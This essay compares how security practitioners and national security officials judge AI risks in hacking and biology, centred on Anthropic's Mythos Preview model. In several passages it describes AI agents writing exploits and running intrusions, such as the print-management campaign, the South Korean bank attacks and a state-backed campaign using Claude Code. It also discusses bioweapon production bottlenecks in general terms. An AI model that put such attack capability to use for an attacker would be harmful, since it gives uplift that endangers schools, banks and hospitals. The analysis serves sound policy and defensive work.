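# Why domain practitioners and national security officials judge the same AI risks differently

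## The two groups and what they are judging

When an AI model shows a new ability in computer hacking, biology or codebreaking, governments need to know how dangerous that ability is, and they can ask two groups. Domain practitioners do the technical work in a field, such as finding flaws in software, designing ciphers or growing viruses in a laboratory. National security officials work in intelligence, defence or security agencies and are responsible for protecting a state from hostile actors. The two groups often reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Practitioners tend to be less alarmed, though there are many exceptions in both groups.

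On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and warns that the fallout could be severe if such abilities spread. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members of this arrangement, also called Project Glasswing, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before comparable models became common. Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in usage credits. It loosened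 the restriction within months, and since October 2026 qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for access, in one of three tiers, to its strongest models, including a later version of Mythos.

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks to make sure they knew of the risk and were preparing for it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders that Friday, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. Six weeks later, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) described a calmer mood among security practitioners, some of whom thought the response was overblown. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep,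 acknowledged that Mythos was a real technical advance but saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers".

A communication gap probably explains some of the disagreement between domain practitioners and national security officials, and better briefings would close it. But the two groups are also judging different things, and briefings would not resolve that part of the disagreement.

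### Who belongs to which group

People often move between the groups. Cynthia Kaiser, who told Reuters that most threats still do not rely on AI, was a senior FBI cybersecurity official before joining the security firm Halcyon. A week after the Mythos announcement, the SANS Institute (2026), a security training body, and several partners published an emergency briefing for corporate security chiefs. Its contributors included Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, the agency that defends US civilian government networks.

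Others hold both roles. A cryptographer at a signals intelligence agency does technical work and has a security clearance, as do some virologists in defence laboratories. Government model testers are a newer example. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, and its agreements with AI companies allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its evaluators do a practitioner's work for officials. Bessent and Powell fit neither definition well, because they answer for the financial system and were reacting to a security worry from outside their field.

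Members of each group also disagree with one another. More than 60 people contributed to the SANS briefing, many of them working security specialists, and its tone is alarmed. Rob T. Lee, the institute's chief of research, said the time between finding a flaw and weaponising it had "collapsed into hours". *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some researchers questioned how much Mythos could do that smaller, openly available models could not. Their doubt was not reassuring, because it implied that attackers already had much of what Anthropic was holding back.

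Officials differed just as much. Dan Richard, a senior technology official at the CIA, called models of this type a "reflection point" for agencies that handle sensitive information, in Defense One's *Advanced AI models bring government to 'reflection point,' CIA official says* (2026). An article by a former acting national cyber director went further, under the headline *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready* (Walden, 2026). Yet in August a panel of senior American and allied officials told a hacking conference to worry less about AI nightmares and more about basic resilience. "The immediate challenge is not runaway AI," said Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). US agencies also had no common policy on Mythos. In April the NSA was using it, although its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain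 risk, while CISA had no access, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### From a capability to harm

A capability is something testers can show a model doing. Four other conditions must all hold before a capability causes harm. The model must make someone better at a harmful task than they would otherwise be, and that person must want to do harm. The target must be too weak to withstand the attempt, and the damage must be large enough to matter.

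To hack a system, an attacker needs both a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that someone could misuse, and an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw to break in or cause damage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that both are necessary and that the first does not guarantee the second. Two of the bugs that Anthropic publicised show the difference. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The other had sat for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. Automated tests had missed this flaw, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, judged that it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

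Both bugs were zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of them or has a fix. Officials and practitioners both take zero-days seriously because defenders have no patch to install. Once a fix is released, the flaw becomes an "N-day", and it stays dangerous on every machine that has not been updated.

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with the other tools available. It depends on the person as well as the model. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a system remotely, went to bed, and woke to a complete working exploit. The uplift for those engineers was very large. An expert who already had good tools would gain less. Uplift also has to be measured against the best alternative. If a free model could have produced the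 same exploit with somewhat more effort, Mythos only saved that extra effort. According to CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026), Greg Barbaccia, the US federal chief information officer, expected the model to make a novice attacker more efficient but thought its effect on defended networks was unproven.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not convey, such as recognising by eye that a cell culture is going wrong. Without it, someone who gets a correct protocol from a model may still be unable to carry it out. This limits uplift most in biology, where a person has to do the physical work, and much less in hacking, where a model can run the code and check immediately whether it works.

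The next thing to judge is the actor. In its glossary of risk terms, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2010) distinguishes an adversary, who may have only the intent to do harm, from a threat, which has both the intent and the means. The department calls an adversary's means "capability", but a model's capability becomes an adversary's only through access and uplift. Much of what governments know about intent comes from spying, and it often reaches policymakers as a classified assessment. Only people with security clearance may see the evidence for such an official judgment, and sometimes only they may see its conclusion. A practitioner outside government can inspect code as well as any official can, but cannot inspect the evidence that a particular foreign unit wants to use it.

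The last two links are the target and the consequences. A flaw may never matter in a program that isn't connected to anything important, but the same flaw may matter a great deal in a hospital, or in a water utility with old equipment and two overworked technicians. Practitioners usually know their own systems well, while officials have to think about the worst-defended organisation in the country.

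### Risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts compress the later links of this chain into a formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The idea is standard. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, which reviewed more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, found that the literature centres on these three factors. The engineering reference SEBoK's *Risk (glossary)* repeats definitions that go back to RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005). Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack causes damage. Here the word does not mean a flaw in a program. Consequence is the size and type of the damage. When analysts measure consequence in money and threat over a year, multiplying the three factors gives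 an expected annual loss.

A model's test score does not appear anywhere in the formula. It is evidence about the first two factors, and people can accept the evidence and still disagree about everything else. Take a result from Britain's government testers. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a 32-step simulated takeover of a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, with no active defenders present. Suppose a practitioner and an official both accept this, and each estimates the risk that an AI-assisted attack shuts down a large payments company. The figures here are invented:

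| | Practitioner | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: chance of an attempt in a year | 2% | 10% |
| Vulnerability: chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 20% |
| Consequence: loss if it succeeds | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Risk: expected loss per year | $0.5 million | $100 million |

The two differ by a factor of 5 on threat, 4 on vulnerability and 10 on consequence, and so by a factor of 200 on risk. They can both be reasonable. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10, or more, is not uncommon in mature risk assessments of natural and industrial hazards, fields with far better data than AI-assisted crime. The direction of the differences does need explaining. The gap reaches 200 only because the official's estimates are higher on all three factors, whereas random differences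 would go both ways and partly cancel. This suggests that the two people have different information, different incentives or different past cases in mind.

The National Research Council found the formula suitable for breaking risk into parts but inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism, because the factors are not independent when an intelligent adversary is involved. Attackers look for weak targets, so threat depends on vulnerability, and attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. A model like Mythos changes several terms at once. It makes exploits easier to produce, so attacks are more likely to succeed and more attackers are drawn in, but defenders using the same model remove the flaws those attackers were counting on. Analysts can handle some of this with conditional probabilities, but the council concluded that the feedbacks cannot be represented so simply. The formula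 is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are about facts, such as the hard question of whether Mythos Preview can find flaws that earlier models would have missed. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that the model was clearly better at developing exploits but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain, because Project Glasswing had probably brought a surge in spending on the search. Part of the early argument over whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good came from a mix-up, because some of the comparisons used an earlier internal version of Mythos. Secrecy slows such disputes. At the time of Anthropic's announcement, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the company could not responsibly publish their details, and outsiders had to judge from the small remainder.

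People who agree on the facts can still disagree about probabilities. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities. A practitioner may expect a similar rate in the future. An official may reply that the rate was low because writing exploits took scarce expert labour, which the new models supply. No test available in April 2026 could have shown which of them was right.

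The remaining kind of disagreement is about how much risk to accept. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) defines acceptable risk as the level at which, given the costs and benefits of reducing it, no action is warranted. Imagine that the practitioner and the official agree on an expected loss of $10 million a year, and that a protective programme costing $8 million would halve it. On expected losses alone, the programme is not worth funding because it saves only $5 million. The official might still want it because the loss would come as one national emergency rather than as steady annual losses. Willis and colleagues recommended that estimates of terrorism risk allow for differences in what citizens value, which implies that no single weighting is correct. Officials do not always favour caution. Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at DHS, argued at the August conference that the greatest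 risk was losing leadership in AI, and that trying to minimise other risks could lead to that loss.

In public argument, people mix the three kinds of dispute together. A researcher who calls Mythos overhyped may mean that older models could do the same things, that few criminals will bother, or that the disruption from emergency patching does more harm than it prevents. An official who calls it a national security risk may accept all of the researcher's technical points. New tests can help with the first kind of dispute and a record of past forecasts can help with the second, but only a political decision can settle the third.

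The disagreement between the two groups depends on several questions. Do hacking scores predict attacks on defended networks, and do biology scores predict what a person can do at a laboratory bench? Which past cases are similar enough to serve as a reference class for estimating how often such abilities lead to harm? Do officials with classified assessments know something that would change practitioners' minds? How much do incentives and institutional habits distort each side's judgment, and which side was right in earlier disputes? A policymaker usually has to act before these questions are answered, and has to decide how much a consensus of practitioners should count against an assessment that most of them are not allowed to read.

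## Why many security researchers and biologists judge the risk as limited

Many of the security researchers who thought the response to Mythos was overblown accepted that the model was very good at finding software flaws, but doubted that a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back. Biologists who play down AI-assisted weapons similarly argue that a model can supply instructions, but that past weapons programmes seldom lacked them. Both groups reason that speeding up a step that wasn't the bottleneck does little for the whole process.

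### Software security

AI was already finding many software flaws before Mythos. A vulnerability researcher with early access to the model told Reuters that AI had been turning up "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months if not years. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* points out that Anthropic had credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 zero-days, some of them decades old. The security firm Aisle also tested eight cheap, openly available models on one of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight found it, although Aisle gave them the relevant piece of code instead of making them search a whole program.

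Somebody then has to check each reported flaw, because models can describe flaws that do not exist. jericho.blog's *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (2026) argues that people will have to fact-check every claimed vulnerability for the near future. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie noted that Anthropic had reported 89% agreement on severity across the 198 cases its contractors reviewed, but had not published the number of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. If that number is high, skilled people still have to sort through the model's reports.

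Security teams must then rank the flaws, since no organisation can fix everything at once and most real flaws never lead to an attack. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports research by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that attackers had exploited 1% of the vulnerabilities discovered by AI as of July 2026, though they may yet exploit more.

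Fixing flaws is the slowest part. An update can break the software around it, so large organisations test updates before installing them, and some industrial equipment has no practical way to receive them. Other flaws are hard to recognise. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, imagines a medical database that only doctors with US citizenship may read. The program also lets in nurse practitioners with US citizenship, and the code doesn't state the rule. Skill at reading code can't settle whether that is a mistake, because someone has to know or decide what the rule is. The researcher with early access thought this backlog of checking and fixing was the bigger challenge posed by models like Mythos.

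Skilled attackers were already succeeding without AI. Cynthia Kaiser, the former FBI official, told Reuters that adversaries had "gotten really good without AI" and that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, were happening in under an hour. Stryker (2026), of the firm Fable Security, wrote that the groups that breach organisations aren't waiting for Mythos. Many attacks do not use a software flaw. Saxe describes a computer worm that could spread just by persuading people to hand over their passwords and card details. Patching would not stop it, and skill at finding flaws would be of little use in building it.

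Mythos was also hard to use well. Anthony Grieco, the chief security officer of Cisco, told Reuters that organisations needed a lot of computing power and a rigorous "harness", the software environment in which a model runs with specific instructions and limits. He compared an unprepared user to a cyclist put in a Formula One car, who might manage to drive it straight. Given all this, Isaac Evans of Semgrep thought the official response went beyond what anyone knew about how the model's abilities "will translate in the field".

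However, ranking and fixing flaws are mostly jobs for defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw that works against one target. If fixing is slow, faster discovery leaves more flaws open for longer, which seems like a reason for alarm. The case that the risk is limited therefore rests largely on Kaiser's point that attackers already had what they needed.

The security firm Securin, which sells help with vulnerability backlogs, agrees that finding vulnerabilities stopped being the hard part some time ago. But it still concludes that Bessent and Powell were not overreacting when they called in the banks, because Mythos took away the time that organisations had counted on to deal with their backlog. Ellis (2026) takes a more moderate view in *Dichotomies*, expecting the fundamentals of security work to stay the same while the tempo and urgency increase. On that view, a well-run bank needs to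 do the same things faster, while an organisation that was already behind is in much more trouble.

### Biology

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes rather than a bench scientist, makes the fullest case that the biological risk is limited. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she observes that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology, from DNA synthesis to the gene-editing method CRISPR, to let unskilled people make biological weapons. She thinks they have repeatedly overrated explicit knowledge, which can be written down in a protocol, and underrated tacit knowledge.

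Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent extensive protocols and samples to the plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that was to produce it. Even with a superpower's backing, the plant's staff needed five years. One difficulty was that they lacked knowledge the protocols did not contain, which they gained only when scientists from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, local conditions and the expertise on site took three more years. The final weapon was different from the one designed in Russia.

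The visiting scientists could close the gap because much tacit knowledge passes between people only when they work side by side, sometimes without either of them noticing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a team that has worked together for years knows things that no single member knows, and that this knowledge tends to disappear when the team splits up. A covert programme usually starts with little relevant expertise, and organising itself to avoid detection makes learning harder.

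She also argues that the makers of a biological agent would still have to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to spread it before they had a weapon. Each stage requires different skills, and a failure at any of them can ruin the earlier work. Both the American and Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve. Most assessments of AI cover the first stage, the design of an agent, and so leave out most of the difficulty.

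Laboratory practitioners give a similar account of ordinary bench work. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who had decades of hands-on experience, and compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by apprenticeship. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to control a pipette, a precise dropper, as they intend. A protocol may tell them to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample, and a novice who gets it wrong will ruin the material without knowing why. Money does not remove this difficulty. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors and microbiologists, sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and harmed nobody.

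Olvera reports in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that, apart from the question of skill, practitioners regard biological weapons as bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control its timing, and can't easily protect their own side without revealing the plan. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so Olvera thinks it has not yet much changed which weapon a violent person would choose.

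Olvera also asked two specialists how many Americans have the skill and the laboratory access to misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 people in academic biology. He judged that 20,000 to 30,000 of them knew the general techniques and had the equipment, and that about a third of those could work out the key method from published papers, which left 6,000 to 10,000. Including private companies could multiply that number by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network began with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry scientists and technicians, and estimated that 40 to 70 of them qualified.

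The two results differ by a factor of about 100, and most of the difference comes from one assumption. Montague reduced his estimate by assuming that only 1 person in 10 has the necessary know-how, 1 laboratory in 10 has the right equipment, and 1 person in 100 could work unsupervised for the several hundred days that the project would take. Without the last assumption, his answer would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's. The specialists also disagreed about how hard one technical step is, but the largest factor is whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night. That is a question about supervision and security, and people whose job is to catch insiders may know as much about it as virologists do.

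### Practitioners who disagree

Some security experts shared officials' alarm about Mythos. Zach Lewis, who runs information security at a university of health sciences in St. Louis, told Fortune (2026) that attackers would no longer need a background in coding because they could have an agent do the work. Although Schneier and Lie had doubts about Anthropic's evidence, they worried about unusual systems such as medical devices and industrial controls. They expected Mythos to do worst on these systems when used alone, but an attacker who knew one of those fields well could supply what the model lacked, and Anthropic's own engineers would not have the knowledge to check those systems first.

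Headlines are a poor guide to how widespread the alarm was. Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic's New Hacker AI* relies mainly on Anthropic's own researchers and the British government's AI Security Institute. Unlike most outside sceptics, the Anthropic researchers had seen the model, Mythos, at work, but they also had a stake in its reputation. People with access still disagreed, since the calm researcher whom Reuters quoted had also used Mythos.

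In biology, the most direct challenge to the view that the risk is limited comes from people who think models are acquiring tacit knowledge. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a test in which virologists and models had to work out why an experiment had gone wrong. The experts scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and the best model of early 2025 scored about 45%. Moulange finds that biosecurity experts who call tacit knowledge an insurmountable barrier have often never heard of the test. He concedes that the test cannot measure physical skills such as handling a pipette.

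Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which built the test, offered an explanation in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. People may call this knowledge tacit only because they can't remember so many scattered facts without years of experience to connect them to, whereas a model can store them without that experience. If he is right, some of what practitioners regard as unteachable is a very large amount of ordinary information.

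Ben Ouagrham-Gormley anticipates this objection in her article. She accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, but says that analysts who define all tacit knowledge this way leave out habits people don't know they have and knowledge that only a team holds. She also points out that AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice can contain critical errors, which a non-expert could not spot.

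Much of the dispute is about whether a current model is more like the protocols that Stepnogorsk received or the scientists who came to help. Unlike a protocol, a model can suggest why a culture failed from a photograph and answer follow-up questions, but it can't stand at the bench and notice that someone is holding the tube wrongly. The comparison is limited because Stepnogorsk was a production plant, and a small group might attempt something far more modest. Even so, current models probably fall between the two, and are closer to the visiting scientists than any earlier technology was.

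The two sides are closer on who would benefit. Moulange agrees that novices have gained little so far, since they fail with or without help. The most capable state programmes need no help with known agents. He expects people with doctorates and moderately capable groups to gain the most, because they are close enough to success for good advice to matter. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed by Transformer also worried more about skilled people than about novices. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that experts are better placed to use what a model tells them, though they would still have to test it in the laboratory. The common reassurance that a chatbot cannot turn an amateur into a weapons maker may therefore be true, but it does not cover the more skilled people Moulange is worried about.

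### How long the obstacles will last

Practitioners know today's obstacles better than anyone else, but they don't necessarily know how fast AI will overcome them, and close familiarity can make the speed of progress harder to see. On Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan called Mythos "a real but incremental step" and warned about "shifting baseline syndrome", the tendency to overlook a huge change because it happened in small steps. They thought experts were as prone to it as the public. A researcher who compares Mythos with last month's model sees a modest improvement, but no model from five years earlier could have found the same flaws.

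The Reuters article also included signs that some of these obstacles were shrinking. The early-access researcher said that Mythos found more flaws with less careful instructions than older models needed, which lowers the barrier to entry. Nick Adam of the financial firm State Street expected the problems with computing power and harnesses to "be solved pretty quickly". Nine days before the article appeared, Google announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a new software flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a mass scale.

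Evidence from the autumn weakened the practitioners' case. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a campaign that the security firm GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August, one operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator used a cheap model that anyone can download.

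A few weeks later, somebody began attacking South Korean banks. By early October, at least nine had disclosed attacks or appeared in local reports as targets, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). The security firm CrowdStrike traced the campaign to a probable suspect, a 26-year-old in southern China who had used a free AI hacking tool with Anthropic's Claude and other models. When Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled person to do, he answered, "All of it." Meyers also blamed the victims' poor basic security. Several intrusions came through side systems for employees or loan brokers, which the institutions had protected less well than their core banking platforms.

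Both cases support part of what the practitioners said in May. Restricting Mythos would not have prevented either case, since neither depended on it. Nor did they require a spectacular new flaw, and prompt patching or ordinary security testing would have stopped much of the damage. But the practitioners had also predicted that better models would not immediately let attackers carry out operations they couldn't before, and within five months AI had let at least one person do so. Where the practitioners were wrong, they had been thinking mainly of skilled attackers. Kaiser was right that professionals had little need of AI, but the supply of professionals had limited the number of attacks, and AI agents have loosened that limit.

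Biology has had no comparable event, and its obstacles are more physical. But Olvera writes that none of the difficulties of bench work is permanent. Drug companies already run automated laboratories that experts have tuned for particular tasks, and even the most sceptical people she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judges that the physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening.

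If a model supplied the missing know-how to everyone who already had the equipment and the access, Montague's rough estimate of 40 to 70 people would rise to 400 to 700, and Sharkey's of 6,000 to 10,000 would rise to 20,000 to 30,000. Those are large increases, but almost none of these people want to hurt anyone. "They're busy," the biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer. Colleagues might also still notice a secret project.

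An increase like that would matter little if attacks have been rare mainly because few people want to make such weapons, but it could matter a great deal if some people have wanted to and lacked the skill. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been too few biological attacks to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier. Practitioners know from experience that the work is hard, but that experience gives them no special insight into how many people have considered it and given up.

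Evidence on how quickly AI is lowering the skill barrier would be easier to collect. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to watch working scientists use AI tools and record what they can do, where they get stuck and how they solve the problem. Moulange disagrees with her about most of this but wants the same information, and says he knows of no thorough, regular survey that gathers it.

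## Why security and defence officials judge it differently

Officials who worry about AI-assisted attacks can accept most of what practitioners say about how hard such attacks are. But they start their assessment with the people who might attack. An agency that watches foreign hacking units, which have budgets, patience and orders, wants to know what those units would do with a better tool. An obstacle that stops nearly everyone else does little to reassure the agency if those units can get past it.

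In early 2026 the US defence department tried to make Anthropic lift its last restrictions on military use of its models, and treated the company as a security risk when it refused. Some officials are alarmed about what rivals and criminals will do with AI. Others, and sometimes the same people, think the greater danger is that their own side will adopt it too slowly.

### Planning for capable attackers

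In 2025, according to Just Security, Anthropic exposed a spying campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations autonomously. The hacking tools were fairly unsophisticated, and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. A practitioner could reasonably take this as evidence of how much AI still could not do. An official would notice that a group known to want to break in had obtained a leading American model and was willing to rely on it. The hackers still lacked skill, which better models might supply.

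Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had made a broader forecast that May, in an assessment of how AI would affect hacking up to 2027. It judged that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and more frequent. It also expected a divide between organisations that kept pace and a large number that did not, and it has to plan for both groups.

Officials are also responsible for preventing disasters that have never happened before. A software company that takes a threat too seriously wastes some of its engineers' time, but if a government doesn't take the same threat seriously enough, people may be unable to withdraw money or get hospital treatment, and officials will get the blame. So it can make sense for officials to act on a probability that a practitioner would call low.

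Officials act even earlier because old systems take so long to replace. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals will have tools as good as Mythos within two years, and that replacing the most fragile hospital systems will take five. If criminals get the tools in two years, the hospitals will be exposed for three years if the agency starts now, and for five if it waits until then. The agency therefore has to start even though it thinks there is an 80% chance that the tools won't arrive that soon. Encryption takes even longer to replace. British guidance from 2025 gives organisations until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and in December 2026 US officials urged a faster switch.

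An obvious weakness of this reasoning is that it could justify preparing for almost anything. A long lead time is a reason to decide early, but it doesn't make the threat more likely. The argument is strongest for measures worth taking anyway, such as replacing software that nobody can update, and weaker for measures that would be an expensive waste if the threat never came.

### What governments did after Mythos

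The meetings with banks in April were the most visible official response. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre began urgent discussions about the risk to banks and markets. *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that central banks do not usually hold emergency discussions over a single AI model.

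Officials wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos model as well as guard against it. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before it made Mythos available outside the company. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model. Just Security reports that some agencies were already getting around a presidential ban on Anthropic's products to test the model's defensive uses. But the administration was reportedly resisting Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access. Wider access would have helped more defenders, but it would also have given the model more places to leak from. One group had already gained access without permission through an Anthropic vendor.

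In May the White House considered an executive order that would let the government examine powerful models before release. President Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological advantage, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

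The order directs the government to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains. Officials will use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

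Participation is voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A source told Axios that David Sacks, an adviser who had by then left the White House, had secured both the shorter window and the voluntary approach, against others who wanted mandatory testing.

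The official case for the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reflects an alarmed view of AI. In a one-page summary, the House Republican Policy Committee warned that models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with minimal human input. But the order opens by praising the administration for slashing constraints on AI developers and refusing to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. It was a mild measure for a government that had called in the heads of the largest banks two months earlier. Officials still believed in the threat, but they were also afraid of slowing down the companies that kept the United States ahead.

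### Biological weapons

US policy on AI and biology also combines a warning with limited action. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. Its main remedy was to screen orders for synthetic DNA and the customers placing them, which would leave scientists free to use AI. This fits what practitioners say about physical bottlenecks, because screening tries to stop attackers when they seek the material needed to carry out a design.

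Defence specialists disagree about whether the threat deserves the attention it gets. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni argues that it does not. Mauroni is a former US Army chemical officer who has directed the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, so his career has been in defence against such weapons rather than in a virology laboratory.

Mauroni begins with a list of requirements for making a biological weapon, which the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg drew up in 2005. The maker must obtain the right strain of a pathogen, handle it correctly, grow it so that it keeps the right properties, store it and produce it in quantity, and then disperse it. Mauroni grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the three middle steps, which is more than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concedes. But he thinks obtaining the strain and dispersing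 it remain big obstacles, and complains that warnings about AI always leave them out.

Mauroni also argues that few people would attempt an AI-assisted attack. He sees no reason for states with weapons programmes to ask a model for a new agent when they already have older ones that work, and he notes that an angry loner could buy a rifle instead. He challenges his opponents to name a terrorist group with such ambitions, and asks whether they are still fantasising about apocalyptic death cults. He wants intelligence agencies to find and act against the few people who might try, and laboratories to improve their security, rather than governments to regulate AI models. He also thinks a future pandemic is much more likely than an AI-assisted attack and has a better claim on public money.

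This argument starts with the adversary, as officials do, but reaches the practitioners' conclusion. It is persuasive about states that want a familiar weapon, but less so about small groups. Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic cult, did try, although its attack was three decades ago. The challenge to name a group also proves little when it is put to people without security clearances, because intelligence agencies might well not publicly name a group they were watching.

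Mauroni wrote partly in reply to other specialists who think the current effort is misdirected. He thinks the attacks they fear are all remote compared with the next natural outbreak. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, argue that AI companies concentrate too much on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus. They want separate tests for chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person, and more attention to states and organised groups. Junaid Nabi of RAND worries about defences, because he says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spends more than $500 million on genetic surveillance that can detect natural variants but would miss an AI-designed sequence unlike any known organism. These specialists therefore differ in which threats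 concern them as well as in how alarmed they are.

### The case for moving faster

The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, expressed the opposite worry in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. It stated that AI would redefine warfare and that the United States had to accelerate its "military AI dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

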